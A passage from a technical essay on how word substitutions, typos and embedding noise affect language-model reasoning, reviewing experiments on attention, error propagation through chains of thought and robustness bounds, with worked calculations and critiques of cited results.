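Accuracy may drop after a swap because the model was reasoning from the words and lost one it needed, or because it never reasoned and the swap stopped it from recognising a familiar problem. Jiang and colleagues favour the second explanation and call the models "not yet genuine reasoners". *Semantic Deception* (2025) goes further, concluding that models depend on statistical associations from training and that "reasoning" is a misleading word for what they do. In its experiments, models struggled with simple additions when the meaning of the words interfered.

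Experiments can tell these explanations apart. Suppose that a model fails the pens problem after the change from "packs" to "bundles". Adding the sentence "A bundle is a pack" would restore the link between the two mentions, but make the problem look even less like a standard one. If the model then answers correctly, it had lacked the link, and if it still fails, it probably depended on the familiar form. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) defines its substitutions inside the prompt, for instance by stating that "short" means "long". Running every altered problem with and without such a definition would make the benchmark a test for lost cues.

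The opposite approach keeps all the cues and changes only how familiar the names are. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces real people, places or things with fictitious ones while keeping the template and the expression for the answer the same. If no step depends on the name, a missing cue can't explain a consistent drop in performance.

An experimenter can also keep a familiar puzzle recognisable but change its logic so that the well-known answer is wrong. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, did this with the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize, and switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. In their version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep, which the contestant wants. The host can't tell the sheep apart and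 opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, which turns out to be the ordinary one.

- If the contestant first picked the golden sheep, which has a probability of 1/3, the host was certain to show the ordinary sheep.
- If the contestant first picked the car, also 1/3, the host had two sheep to choose from and showed the ordinary one half the time. This case has a probability of 1/6.
- If the contestant first picked the ordinary sheep, the host could only have shown the golden one, which didn't happen.

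The chance that the contestant already has the golden sheep is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so it is better to stay. Several models answered "switch", which is strong evidence of pattern matching on that puzzle, since the prompt contained every fact needed for the right answer.

Avena and colleagues also disguised classic puzzles as new stories, keeping the probabilities the same. The models, which included GPT-5.4, were almost perfect on the well-known versions and scored over 20% lower on the disguised ones. Those that answered without a chain of thought did worst. But the comparison covers only a handful of puzzles, and a whole new story is harder to read than a swapped synonym. The stronger models also sometimes recognised the original puzzle despite the disguise.

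A reader who is thrown off by a single word may still be reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed one word in everyday cause-and-effect problems so that the right answer changed too. People and 46 open-weight models often failed on the same versions. If such errors showed that models don't reason, they would show the same about people.

Both explanations are probably right for some problems. Models are likely to recognise famous puzzles because their exact wording occurs so often in training data. But if paraphrasing GSM8K problems lowers recent models' scores by only about a point, recognition of exact wording can't explain much of their success on that benchmark. Under either explanation, a small embedding perturbation δ should do less harm than a swap, because if it leaves "packs" recognisable, it should also leave the familiar phrase around it recognisable. Like the main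 argument, this assumes that the network responds only slightly to a small shift.

### What changes inside the model

Replacing "packs" with "bundles" changes how attention links the words. For each token, the network computes a vector called a query and compares it with another vector, called a key, for every earlier token. Each comparison gives a score *s*, and the weight on earlier token *j* is

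*w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ).

In the pens problem, eleven words (counting numbers) come before the second "packs", and one of them is the first "packs". Suppose the two score 3 against each other and the other ten words score 0. The first "packs" then gets e³ / (e³ + 10), or 67%, of the weight. If "bundles" replaces one "packs" and the score drops to 2, the share falls to 42%. The scores are invented, but they illustrate how a synonym can weaken the link between two words without removing it.

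Real models have at least two mechanisms for finding an earlier mention. Each layer has several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some heads copy exact tokens and others copy the meaning of whole words. To separate the two kinds, the researchers gave models a list of ten words followed by the start of a matching list, such as translations, synonyms or the same words again. They disabled one kind of head by replacing its output with its average value.

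Disabling the meaning heads lowered accuracy on synonyms and translations but not on exact copying. Disabling the exact-token heads stopped models from copying nonsense but left their performance on meaning-based tasks intact. With 32 of its exact-token heads disabled, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, writing "many times" where the text had "in many cases". The four models tested were small, and the separation between the two kinds of heads was weaker for single-token words.

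If this holds for the pens problem, a model writing "4 packs of" can use both mechanisms to find the 6. An exact-token head can match the earlier "packs of" and copy what came next. After "4 bundles of", there is no exact match, so the model would have to rely on the heads that match meaning. Feucht and colleagues tested word lists, so applying their result to arithmetic is an inference.

In a short problem, matching by meaning should usually be enough. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) tested whether models could find a passage from a description that shared no words with it. They succeeded about 95% of the time when the passage was near the question, but only 0% to 16% of the time at distances of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The pens problem is only a few dozen tokens long, but the same swap could do much more harm if the two mentions were far apart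 in a long document.

Words also help a model retrieve what it learned in training. According to *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026), removing the key words of a topic markedly reduces a model's ability to recall facts about it. A familiar phrase might help a model retrieve a solution method in the same way, although the experiment tested the recall of facts.

*Fragile Reasoning* looks inside models for the point where a change of wording leads to a wrong answer. The researchers made altered versions of 677 GSM8K problems, 341 with new names and 336 with new number formats, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". A flip is a problem that the model solved in the original version and failed in the altered one. For 60 flips per model, the researchers then tried activation patching:

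1. They ran the original problem and saved the vectors that each layer produced.
2. They ran the altered problem, but at the tokens that differed, they overwrote one layer's vectors with the saved ones.
3. They checked whether the right answer came back, and repeated this for every layer.

In a separate test, they deleted the output of either a layer's attention part or its feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector individually.

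| Model | Flips, all problems | Flips, names | Flips, number formats | Patching restores the answer | Deleting a feed-forward part restores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

*Fragile Reasoning* concludes that the failures in Llama 3 are local, so that restoring a few vectors in the right layer repairs them, while those in the other two models spread across the network. But in all three models, the deletions restored the right answer more often than patching did, even though they put no information back. Many flips may therefore be cases where the right and wrong answers were nearly tied, and almost any disturbance could restore the right one. With about 30 layers to try, some disturbance is likely to succeed. Patching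 in vectors from an unrelated problem would show how often that happens. General repairs worked much less well than patching, even for Llama 3, where adding the average difference between original and altered vectors fixed only 27 of 222 failures.

The flip rates are hard to accept at face value. They are shares of all the pairs, so Mistral 7B must have solved at least 63.1% of the original problems in the number-format group. Zhu and colleagues measured 39.7% accuracy on GSM8K for a later version of the same model. The prompts and problems differ, but the gap is large. It is also strange that "5 dollars" is so much harder than "$5", which means the same thing. One possible cause is the grading. If the new format led models to write "16 dollars" where the grader expected "16", correct answers would have counted as flips.

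### Typing errors and stray attention

The most detailed account of how altered words disturb attention is about typing errors. Zhu and colleagues changed one letter in 10% of the words in a problem, either to a neighbouring key ("reaspn") or by swapping two letters ("porblem"). For comparison, they added fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen the text but leave its words alone. This is what happened to accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over three samples of 1,000 problems:

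| Model | Original text | Wrong keys | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

A misspelt word splits into rare tokens, which draw a large share of the model's attention. Zhu and colleagues call this attention diversion. In one example, typing errors lengthened a problem from 48 to 63 tokens, and the tokens from the misspelt words took 67% of the attention in the layers the researchers examined. Llama 3.1 8B then answered 4 instead of 14.

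To find out whether the stray attention causes the errors, they ran problems with swapped letters and restored parts of the original computation. They could give the model the attention pattern from the correctly spelt problem, the embeddings of the correct words (the content), or both. They measured the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

recovery = (accuracy after restoring − accuracy with errors) / (original accuracy − accuracy with errors)

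| Restored | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Content only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

The errors had lowered Llama's score by 34 points. Restoring the attention alone lowered it by another 14, while restoring both regained 24. Attending to the right positions doesn't help if the tokens there are wrong. Recovery with both restored is less surprising, since this nearly reruns the original problem. Each figure is based on only 100 problems, so the margins of error are wide. Qwen had lost only 14 points, which makes its percentages especially unreliable, and its −50% isn't distinguishable from zero.

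The amount of stray attention doesn't predict the loss of accuracy well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, models divert more attention to broken pieces than on GSM8K but lose much less accuracy. Which word the error hits matters more. Among GSM8K problems that the model had originally solved, it failed 77% of the time when letter swaps hit a number and 33% when they didn't. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Errors in the relevant part lowered the score by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 for errors in the irrelevant sentence. This difference resembles the one between "a third" and "shop".

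But a changed number can cause a wrong answer without disturbing attention. If 24 becomes 42, it is still an ordinary number, and the problem has a new solution. A model that solves the altered problem correctly is then marked wrong, which can happen in *MSCR*.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, wrong-key typos in 10% of the words lowered accuracy by 18 points in the main experiment, 16 in a test of repair methods, 38 in a test that replaced embeddings, and 5 in an experiment that controlled for prompt length. The prompts and samples differ, and two of the samples have only 100 problems, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a range. In the experiment on length, adding neutral words until the prompt was as long as the misspelt one lowered accuracy by 3 points, which leaves only 2 points for the misspellings themselves.

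Wrong keys lowered GPT-5.4's average score on four benchmarks by 9.3 points with its thinking mode off and by 14.7 with it on. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a longer chain of thought carries early misreadings through more steps. Yet the biggest change was on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text, and the loss grew from 6 points to 23. On GSM8K it grew from 4 to 9, a difference of five problems out of 100, and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, it shrank from 16 to 8.

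One small experiment suggests that a synonym made of ordinary tokens usually won't divert attention the way these typing errors do. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on problems in which some words were replaced by others that sound the same, as happens when software transcribes speech. The replacements were normal words that didn't break into unusual pieces. Accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems was 95% with the original text, 93% to 94% with the replacements, and 79% with swapped letters.

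"Bundles" is as ordinary a word as "packs", so if it causes errors, the reason is more likely its weaker link to "packs of 6" than how it is split into tokens. The tokenizer could still split a rare synonym into pieces, as it does a misspelling. Whether it does depends on the model's vocabulary, and even the same word can be split in more than one way. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which can be one token or three. Some of the loss that Zheng and Saparov found with random WordNet synonyms, such as "repasts" for "meals", may come from this splitting. Comparing synonyms that stay whole with synonyms that are split would show how much.

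## How a disturbance passes through the reasoning steps

A near-synonym that weakens one cue puts one step at risk. According to the argument's third premise, the loss then carries into later steps. Whether it also grows depends on where the error is and whether the model can still correct it. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) cites earlier work on a "snowball" effect, in which small errors early in a chain of thought get larger.

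### A chain without repairs

In the simplest model, a chain has *k* steps, and each is independently correct with probability *p*. If the answer is correct only when every step is, it is correct with probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.98, that is about 82% for ten steps and 36% for fifty.

A disturbance that makes every step slightly less reliable does more harm in a longer chain. Lowering *p* from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces the success rate from 90% to 82% over ten steps, and from 61% to 36% over fifty. But replacing "gives away" with "shares" in the pens problem mainly affects the subtraction. If that step drops from 0.99 to 0.80 and the others stay at 0.99, the success rate falls from 97% to 78% in a three-step chain and from 90% to 73% in a ten-step chain. Both chains lose 19% of their correct answers, so the swap does no more relative harm in the longer one. Noise on all the embeddings could affect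 every step, so this calculation doesn't explain why noise would do less harm than a single swap.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing repairs them. Errors in a real chain often share a cause, since a model that misreads "a third" once will probably misread it again. Repairs change the result even more. Suppose a chain that has gone wrong has probability *r* of recovering at each later step. The share of correct chains then goes from *s* to *ps* + *r*(1 − *s*) with every step, and approaches *r* / (*r* + 1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.98 and *r* = 0.1, this limit is 83%. Without repairs, only 13% of chains would still be correct after 100 steps.

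### A limit on how far the answer can move

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, measure how large an error is instead of counting steps as right or wrong. They treat reasoning as a calculation that repeats. A vector *x* stands for the whole question and *h*ₖ for the model's internal state after step *k*. A function *f* computes each state from the previous one and the question:

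*h*₁ = *f*(0, *x*), and then *h*ₖ = *f*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *x*).

Their main assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which means that a change in the inputs of *f* can change its output by no more than a fixed multiple. Writing ‖ ‖ for the length of a vector, they assume

‖*f*(*h*, *x*) − *f*(*h*′, *x*′)‖ ≤ γ‖*h* − *h*′‖ + *C*‖*x* − *x*′‖.

Here γ limits how much of a change in the previous state passes into the next one, and *C* limits how much of a change in the question enters at each step. They also assume that γ is below 1, so that changes in the state shrink. If someone changes the question from *x* to *x* + δ, a limit on the damage follows:

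1. Both chains start from the same state, so after one step they differ by at most *C*‖δ‖.
2. At the second step, at most γ times that difference carries over, and the changed question adds up to *C*‖δ‖ again. The total is at most *C*(1 + γ)‖δ‖.
3. After *K* steps, the total is at most *C*(1 + γ + … + γᴷ⁻¹)‖δ‖, which equals *C*‖δ‖(1 − γᴷ) / (1 − γ).
4. Suppose that the answer stays the same as long as the final state moves by no more than *R*. The change is then safe if ‖δ‖ ≤ *R*(1 − γ) / (*C*(1 − γᴷ)).

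With *C* = 1, γ = 0.5 and *R* = 0.15, the guaranteed tolerance is 0.15 for one step, 0.10 for two and 0.086 for three. More steps lower it further, but never below 0.075.

Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that more steps raise the tolerance, but their derivation doesn't support this. Their formula has an extra term, *A*γᴷ, where *A* is the largest ratio of the change after step 1 to ‖δ‖. With this term, the limit on the damage falls as *K* grows only if *A* is greater than *C* / (1 − γ). But *A* is at most *C*, by the first step of the derivation, and *C* is smaller than *C* / (1 − γ). The derivation doesn't prove that longer chains do worse, either, because the formula covers the worst case and the actual change may be much smaller.

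In this theoretical model, adding reasoning steps never fully removes the effect of a disturbance in the question, because the language model reads the question again at every step and the disturbance enters each time. As *K* grows, the guaranteed tolerance approaches *R*(1 − γ) / *C*. By contrast, if the question is intact, the same inequality implies that an error in a written step shrinks to at most γ times its previous size with each further step, so with γ = 0.5 less than 0.1% of it remains after ten steps.

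To find out what determines γ and *C*, Wang and colleagues analyse linear self-attention, a simplified network that lacks the exponential weighting of real attention. If no question vector is longer than *R*ₓ and no state is longer than *R*ₕ, they get

*C* ≤ η + *sR*ₕ² and γ ≤ √(η² + 4*s*²*R*ₓ²*R*ₕ²),

where η is the fraction of its input that the network passes on directly and *s* depends on the training data. Longer vectors therefore lower the guaranteed tolerance. With η = 0.5, *s* = 0.1 and *R*ₕ = 1, doubling *R*ₓ from 2 to 4 raises the limit on γ from 0.64 to 0.94. The long-run tolerance falls from 0.60*R* to 0.09*R*. This calculation keeps the length of δ fixed while the question vector grows. Real models rescale their vectors in each layer, so the same δ can matter less when the embedding is longer.

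### Testing the limit

For their experiments, Wang and colleagues used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions came from MATH, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The disturbances were neither synonyms nor noise. Each model received every question with 11 to 29 different sets of instructions, for example to solve the problem "efficiently and clearly", so the facts in the question stayed the same. For *M* answers to one question, of which a share *p*ᵢ gave answer *i*, they defined the output fluctuation as

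−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ / log₂ *M*.

Fluctuation is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they all differ. On MATH, it ranged from 0.475 for Llama 2 7B to 0.097 for Qwen3 8B. Across all questions, it correlated at 0.62 with the spread of the input embeddings, 0.51 with the length of the input vector and 0.23 with the length of the final state. As the number of steps specified in the instructions rose from 1 to 16, fluctuation fell and then levelled off.

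The levelling off is consistent with the theory, but the derivation above doesn't predict the fall. Extra steps may give a model more chances to detect a mistake. The correlations are also weak evidence because they pool different models. If the less capable models have longer embeddings, the same correlation with length would appear even if length had no effect.

The estimates of γ raise further doubts. Wang and colleagues fitted it for each model and dataset by treating the inequality as an equation. All twelve values were below 1, as the theory requires, but they ranged from 0.014 to 0.896. If γ were a property of the model alone, Llama 3.1 8B should have similar values across datasets, but it had 0.476 on MATH and 0.014 on GPQA. The version of this model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had values near 0.88 on all three datasets, which should mean that disturbances fade more slowly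 than in the original, but its answers fluctuated less on all three.

Wang and colleagues tested the link with vector length by choosing, for each question, the instructions with the smallest product of input and state vector lengths. This raised accuracy by up to 4.7 points over the best other method for choosing instructions, but gave no gain in two of the six comparisons.

The theory represents every change as a vector δ, which is its main limitation for comparing word swaps with embedding noise. It gives a synonym swap and noise the same guarantee if they have the same ‖δ‖. Noise therefore gets a stronger guarantee only when it is smaller than the distance between the original word's embedding and its replacement's. The theory has no term for whether a change removes a fact.

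The theory also leaves out the choice of tokens between steps. Suppose the software always picks the most probable token, and noise lowers the probability of "24" from 90% to 70%. The model still writes "24", so later steps use the same token as they would without the noise. But if the noise makes "42" the most probable token, the model writes "42" instead. Writing a step out can therefore erase a small error or turn it into a large one, and a Lipschitz condition doesn't allow for such jumps.

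### Errors in the written steps

Other researchers leave the question unchanged and alter the chain of reasoning. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models GSM8K problems and the beginning of a worked solution, either correct or altered, and asked them to finish it. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of alteration changed accuracy by, on average and for five of the models.

| Alteration | Average of 13 | Ministral 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
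|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result, such as 9 × 4 = 15 | −18.0 | −58 | −35 | −25 | −7 | +1 |
| Result in other units, such as seconds for minutes | −8.6 | −33 | −7 | −20 | −8 | −2 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | −2.8 | −7 | −17 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant remarks | −0.4 | −6 | 0 | −4 | 0 | +1 |

Wrong results are the best test of the *p*ᵏ model, which assumes that a language model never recovers from a wrong step. If that were true, a wrong result would nearly always lead to a wrong answer. Ministral 3B came close to this, with its accuracy falling from 80% to 22%. The four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters lost 29 to 58 points, but the four open models with more than 100 billion lost only 3 to 8. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that a partial solution "had a typo" and recalculated the number. The assumption of no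 recovery is therefore badly wrong for the stronger models on problems of this length (3 to 10 steps).

The other alterations are milder than they look. The false equation appears next to the correct one. In the printed examples with irrelevant remarks, the text already contains the final answer, so the model only has to copy it. Some questions don't specify a unit, so an answer in seconds may be correct. The paper's abstract reports a 20% to 30% loss from changed units even for the largest models, but in the detailed results those models lose 1 to 8 points.

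A small error can be harder for a model to correct than a large one. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, changed one to six digits of a calculated result, and presented the altered reasoning to five reasoning models as their own earlier thoughts. In one multiplication, they changed 159,973,388,714,262 to 159,973,389,714,262, and DeepSeek-R1 adopted the wrong digit even though the working was still correct. The more digits the researchers changed, the more often the models caught the error.

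They also tested six word problems with a single digit changed, scoring each model from 0.5 (it never adopted the wrong digit) to 1 (it always did). DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1, o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini 0.5. Telling DeepSeek-R1 that the reasoning contained errors lowered its score only to 0.83. The test was very small, and all five models are from early 2025 or before, but the result suggests that the size of a change is a limited measure of its harm. In the theory of Wang and colleagues, a smaller change is always safer, yet a model may not check a wrong digit if the number still looks plausible.

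The difficulty of the problem matters too. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* took correct chains by Gemma 2 9B, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (an easier forerunner of MMLU-Pro) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The alterations changed numbers or operators on GSM8K and statements on the other two, so the experimenters also swapped the two kinds. The task made far more difference than the kind of error. Altered statements led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, and altered numbers did so in 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic of BIG-Bench Hard.

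The 3.9% is surprisingly low compared with the losses of small models in *Fragile Thoughts*, which also used GSM8K. This is probably because Aravindan and Kejriwal always changed the result of a calculation, which the next step needs. Changing an operator could turn "4 × 6 = 24" into "4 + 6 = 24" and leave the right number for the next step. Gemma was also continuing its own chain rather than someone else's.

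### Spare steps

Reasoning chains often contain more steps than the answer needs. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) took correct chains on hard maths problems and cut everything after the point where the chain was sufficient for the answer. They then removed more steps for as long as the model still reached the right answer in at least four of five tries. On average, their main method kept 18% to 31% of the steps left after the first cut, depending on the model and the problem set.

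If only 10 steps of a 40-step chain are necessary, *p*ᵏ gives an 82% chance of success at *p* = 0.98, instead of 45%. The actual increase is probably smaller, because an altered step can mislead the model in a way that a missing one can't.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) provide the most extensive evidence on altered steps in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They interrupted nine open reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the models' own reasoning chains. Six of the seven interventions affected only the current step, for instance by filling it with random characters, replacing it with a paragraph from Wikipedia, or adding a false mathematical fact. The model then continued each altered chain eight times. In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations were right for almost every problem. Early interventions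 did more harm than late ones, and small models recovered less often. Some chains more than tripled in length during recovery. The test included only problems that all nine models had originally solved, so recovery is probably less common on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

The remaining intervention paraphrased the whole chain of reasoning up to that point. It was meant to be harmless, but it shortened the continuations and lowered accuracy. The paraphrase tended to remove expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which von Recum and colleagues consider central to recovery. Unlike "packs" or "a third", these words carry no facts about the problem, but they lead the model to check its work. A defence that rewords a model's own output as well as the user's question could therefore weaken the model's ability to repair mistakes.

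A model may also withstand changes to its reasoning steps because it hardly uses them. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained versions of a small Qwen model to solve equations. One version restated the current equation after every operation and reached 97.3% accuracy. Another listed the operations without restating the equation and reached 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% of a version that answered directly.

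The researchers then inserted random operations into the chains, such as adding 5 to both sides. These leave the solution unchanged, but a model that follows its own steps has to undo them. When each operation had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random one, the version that restated the equation solved 190 problems, while the version that never restated it solved 428. Restating the equation carries a mistake in one equation over to the next. The version that never restated it depended more on the problem as a whole, and up to 35% of its correct answers came with incorrect steps. Restating the equation at moderate intervals was a compromise between accuracy and robustness.

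Nadgir and colleagues also tested how much of its earlier reasoning a model needs. Qwen3 14B kept 75% of its GSM8K accuracy when it could attend only to the question and the latest 70 tokens of its reasoning, although correct chains ran to about 1,000 tokens. With 70 random earlier tokens instead of the latest 70, it solved no problems. An early mistake can therefore do lasting harm only if newer steps repeat it, whereas the question remains available at every step. Wang and colleagues assume this structure.

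### Mistakes that checking can't find

Errors grow when each step copies a plausible but wrong result from the one before, especially on problems that are hard for the model. The model is more likely to correct an error when the error is obvious or when it can recompute the result from the question, such as the number of pens Ana buys.

Replacing "a third" with "a part" removes the fraction the model needs to check its answer. Suppose the model guesses that Ana gave away half of her 24 pens. It writes that half of 24 is 12, and that 24 − 12 = 12. Both calculations are correct and consistent with the altered question, so neither checking the steps nor rereading the question reveals the mistake. Wang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a numerical problem is changed into a coding problem and no amount of reasoning can answer the original.

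This difference between the two kinds of disturbance doesn't depend on errors growing. The experiments with altered steps provide little evidence about it, because they all kept the question intact. Zhu and colleagues put typing errors in the question, and on average GPT-5.4's thinking mode didn't make up for them.

If embedding noise leaves every word recognisable, the model should be able to repair the mistakes it causes. For example, if noise makes the model write 26 for 4 × 6, both numbers are still in the question, so the model can multiply them again. But the same noise δ usually stays in place while the model writes the whole chain, so a word it misreads the first time may be misread again when it checks.

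## Why small random changes to embeddings are mild

Replacing "packs" with "bundles" changes the embedding at that position to another word's embedding. Gaussian noise can move the embedding just as far, but in thousands of dimensions the move is almost never directly towards any particular word's embedding.

### Length and direction

Suppose every embedding has 4,096 dimensions and length 1, and the embeddings of "packs" and "bundles" have a cosine of 0.5. The cosine measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The squared distance between the two embeddings is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, so swapping the words moves the embedding by a distance of 1.

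Noise with σ = 0.005 shifts each of the embedding's 4,096 numbers a little. Its total length is about σ√4,096 = 0.005 × 64 = 0.32, roughly a third of the swap's length. But its component in any direction fixed in advance, such as the direction from "packs" to "bundles", is typically only about σ, which is 0.5% of the distance to the synonym.

| Change to "packs" | Length | Movement towards "bundles" | Nearest word afterwards |
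|---|---|---|---|
| Swap for "bundles" | 1.00 | 1.00 | bundles |
| Noise, σ = 0.005 | 0.32 | about 0.005 | packs |
| Noise, σ = 0.0156 | 1.00 | about 0.016 | packs |
| Step straight towards "bundles" | 0.32 | 0.32 | packs |
| Longer step straight towards "bundles" | 0.60 | 0.60 | bundles |

Let *v* be the vector from "packs" to "bundles". The disturbed embedding is closer to "bundles" when ‖δ − *v*‖ is less than ‖δ‖. Squaring both sides and cancelling ‖δ‖² leaves

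δ · *v* / ‖*v*‖ > ‖*v*‖ / 2.

The left side is the component of δ towards "bundles", so the condition doesn't depend on the total length of δ. The noise would have to cover half the distance in that one direction, which is 0.5 here. Even if the noise is as long as the swap, 0.5 is 32 standard deviations of that component. In *d* dimensions the figure is √*d* / 2, so noise is even less likely to reach that far in larger embeddings.

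If the vocabulary has 128,000 entries and none is closer than "bundles", the noise's largest component towards any of them is typically about 0.07. The earlier rule, that δ must be shorter than half the distance to the nearest word, is therefore very cautious for random noise. It allows for the worst case, in which δ points straight at that word, and random noise almost never does.

The last two rows of the table change the vector continuously, without swapping any words, yet one of them turns "packs" into "bundles". A continuous change in the direction of another word can therefore have the same effect as a swap. Word substitution and embedding noise usually differ in both size and direction, not just in whether the change is discrete or continuous.

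### Real embeddings

Real embeddings don't all have length 1, and those of two unrelated words aren't usually at right angles. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, measured the embedding tables of 13 small, older models. Three of them have 768 dimensions but very different scales. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from these measurements. They show the distance between two embeddings of average length with the average cosine between them, and the length of noise with σ = 0.1 as a share of the average embedding length.

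| Model | Average length | Average cosine | Distance between two words | Noise with σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base (uncased) | 1.40 | 0.44 | 1.48 | 197% |
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.27 | 4.78 | 70% |
| T5 base | 518 | 0.06 | 710 | 0.5% |

The same σ gives noise twice as long as the average embedding in BERT and negligible noise in T5. To avoid this problem, *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) scales the noise so that its total length is a fixed share α of the total length of the prompt's vectors. The same α can then be used for different models.

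The main result of the worked example also holds in GPT-2. Noise as long as the distance between an average pair of words would need σ = 0.17, and its component towards the other word would still have to reach 2.39, or about 14 standard deviations. Near-synonyms are usually closer together than average pairs, but when the noise is as long as the swap, the required number of standard deviations depends only on the number of dimensions.

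### What the nearest word leaves out

In the invented example, the noise would have to be about seven times as long as the embedding before the nearest word was often wrong. No one would expect a network to reason well with vectors that noisy. Passing the nearest-word test is therefore weak evidence that noise is harmless.

A stricter test is whether the two mentions of "packs" in the pens problem still match each other, since each receives its own noise. With σ = 0.005, the cosine between the two noisy embeddings is still about 0.91. When the noise is as long as the swap, each embedding's length grows to about √2 but the part they share doesn't grow, so their cosine falls to 0.5, the same as between "packs" and "bundles". If attention compared whole embeddings by cosine, noise of this size would weaken the link between the two mentions as much as the synonym does.

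Attention, however, compares queries and keys, which have far fewer dimensions than the embeddings. Suppose a head reads 128 of the 4,096 dimensions and that the features of "packs" and "bundles" lie entirely within those. The head then picks up only 1/32 of the noise's squared length, and the cosine between the two noisy copies of "packs" goes back up to 0.97. The cosine between "packs" and "bundles" stays at 0.5, because the difference between the words lies in dimensions that the head reads. Real heads won't separate the words' features from the noise so cleanly, but the example suggests that noise could do less harm than a swap of the same length because it is spread over every direction, including many that the network doesn't use.

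The same reasoning applies to the output. For a small δ, the log-probability of a token changes by about *g* · δ, where *g* is its gradient with respect to the input embeddings. When δ is random noise, this change is typically about σ‖*g*‖. A δ of the same length pointing along the gradient changes the log-probability by about σ√*N* ‖*g*‖, where *N* is the total number of values in the embeddings. For a 30-token question with 4,096 dimensions per token, √*N* is about 350, so random noise typically has about 1/350 of the effect of an equally long change along the gradient.

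### Separating size from direction

A fair test would compare a word swap with random noise that changes the embedding by the same amount. An experimenter could swap one word in a problem, measure the distance between the old and new embeddings, then restore the word and add noise of that length to its embedding. If the swap still reduced accuracy more, the size of the change alone couldn't explain the difference.

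Moving the embedding from one word to the other in small steps would show whether accuracy falls gradually or all at once. Rounding each noisy vector to the nearest word would show whether the noise has turned any word into another. If rounding returns the original text, it hasn't, so any lost accuracy must come from how the network handles vectors that don't match any word.

Nobody seems to have published the matched-length test for multi-step reasoning, but researchers have run versions of the other two on simpler tasks. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) moved gradually between the embeddings of words such as "apples" and "bananas". They asked Llama 3 8B "Are ★ red?", where ★ was a point on the line between the two embeddings, and the answer shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no". The model answered "yes" all along the line when asked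 whether ★ is a fruit. When they asked for the most common colour of ★, the answer was "green" on part of the line, but not at either end.

For a broader test, they took 50 pairs of things, wrote four yes-or-no questions for each pair, and moved between the two words in 40 steps. They measured how steep the sharpest change in the answer was relative to the total change. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 had sharper transitions than the other four models. They also moved between logical operators, such as AND and OR, and found points in between that behaved like a mixture of the two, although the models often got even the ordinary operators wrong.

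These results support the point about direction, since a vector partway to "bananas" already changes the answer. A partial step from "gives away" towards "shares" might likewise weaken the cue for subtraction while the nearest word is still "gives away". But each question needed only one short answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a chain of thought.

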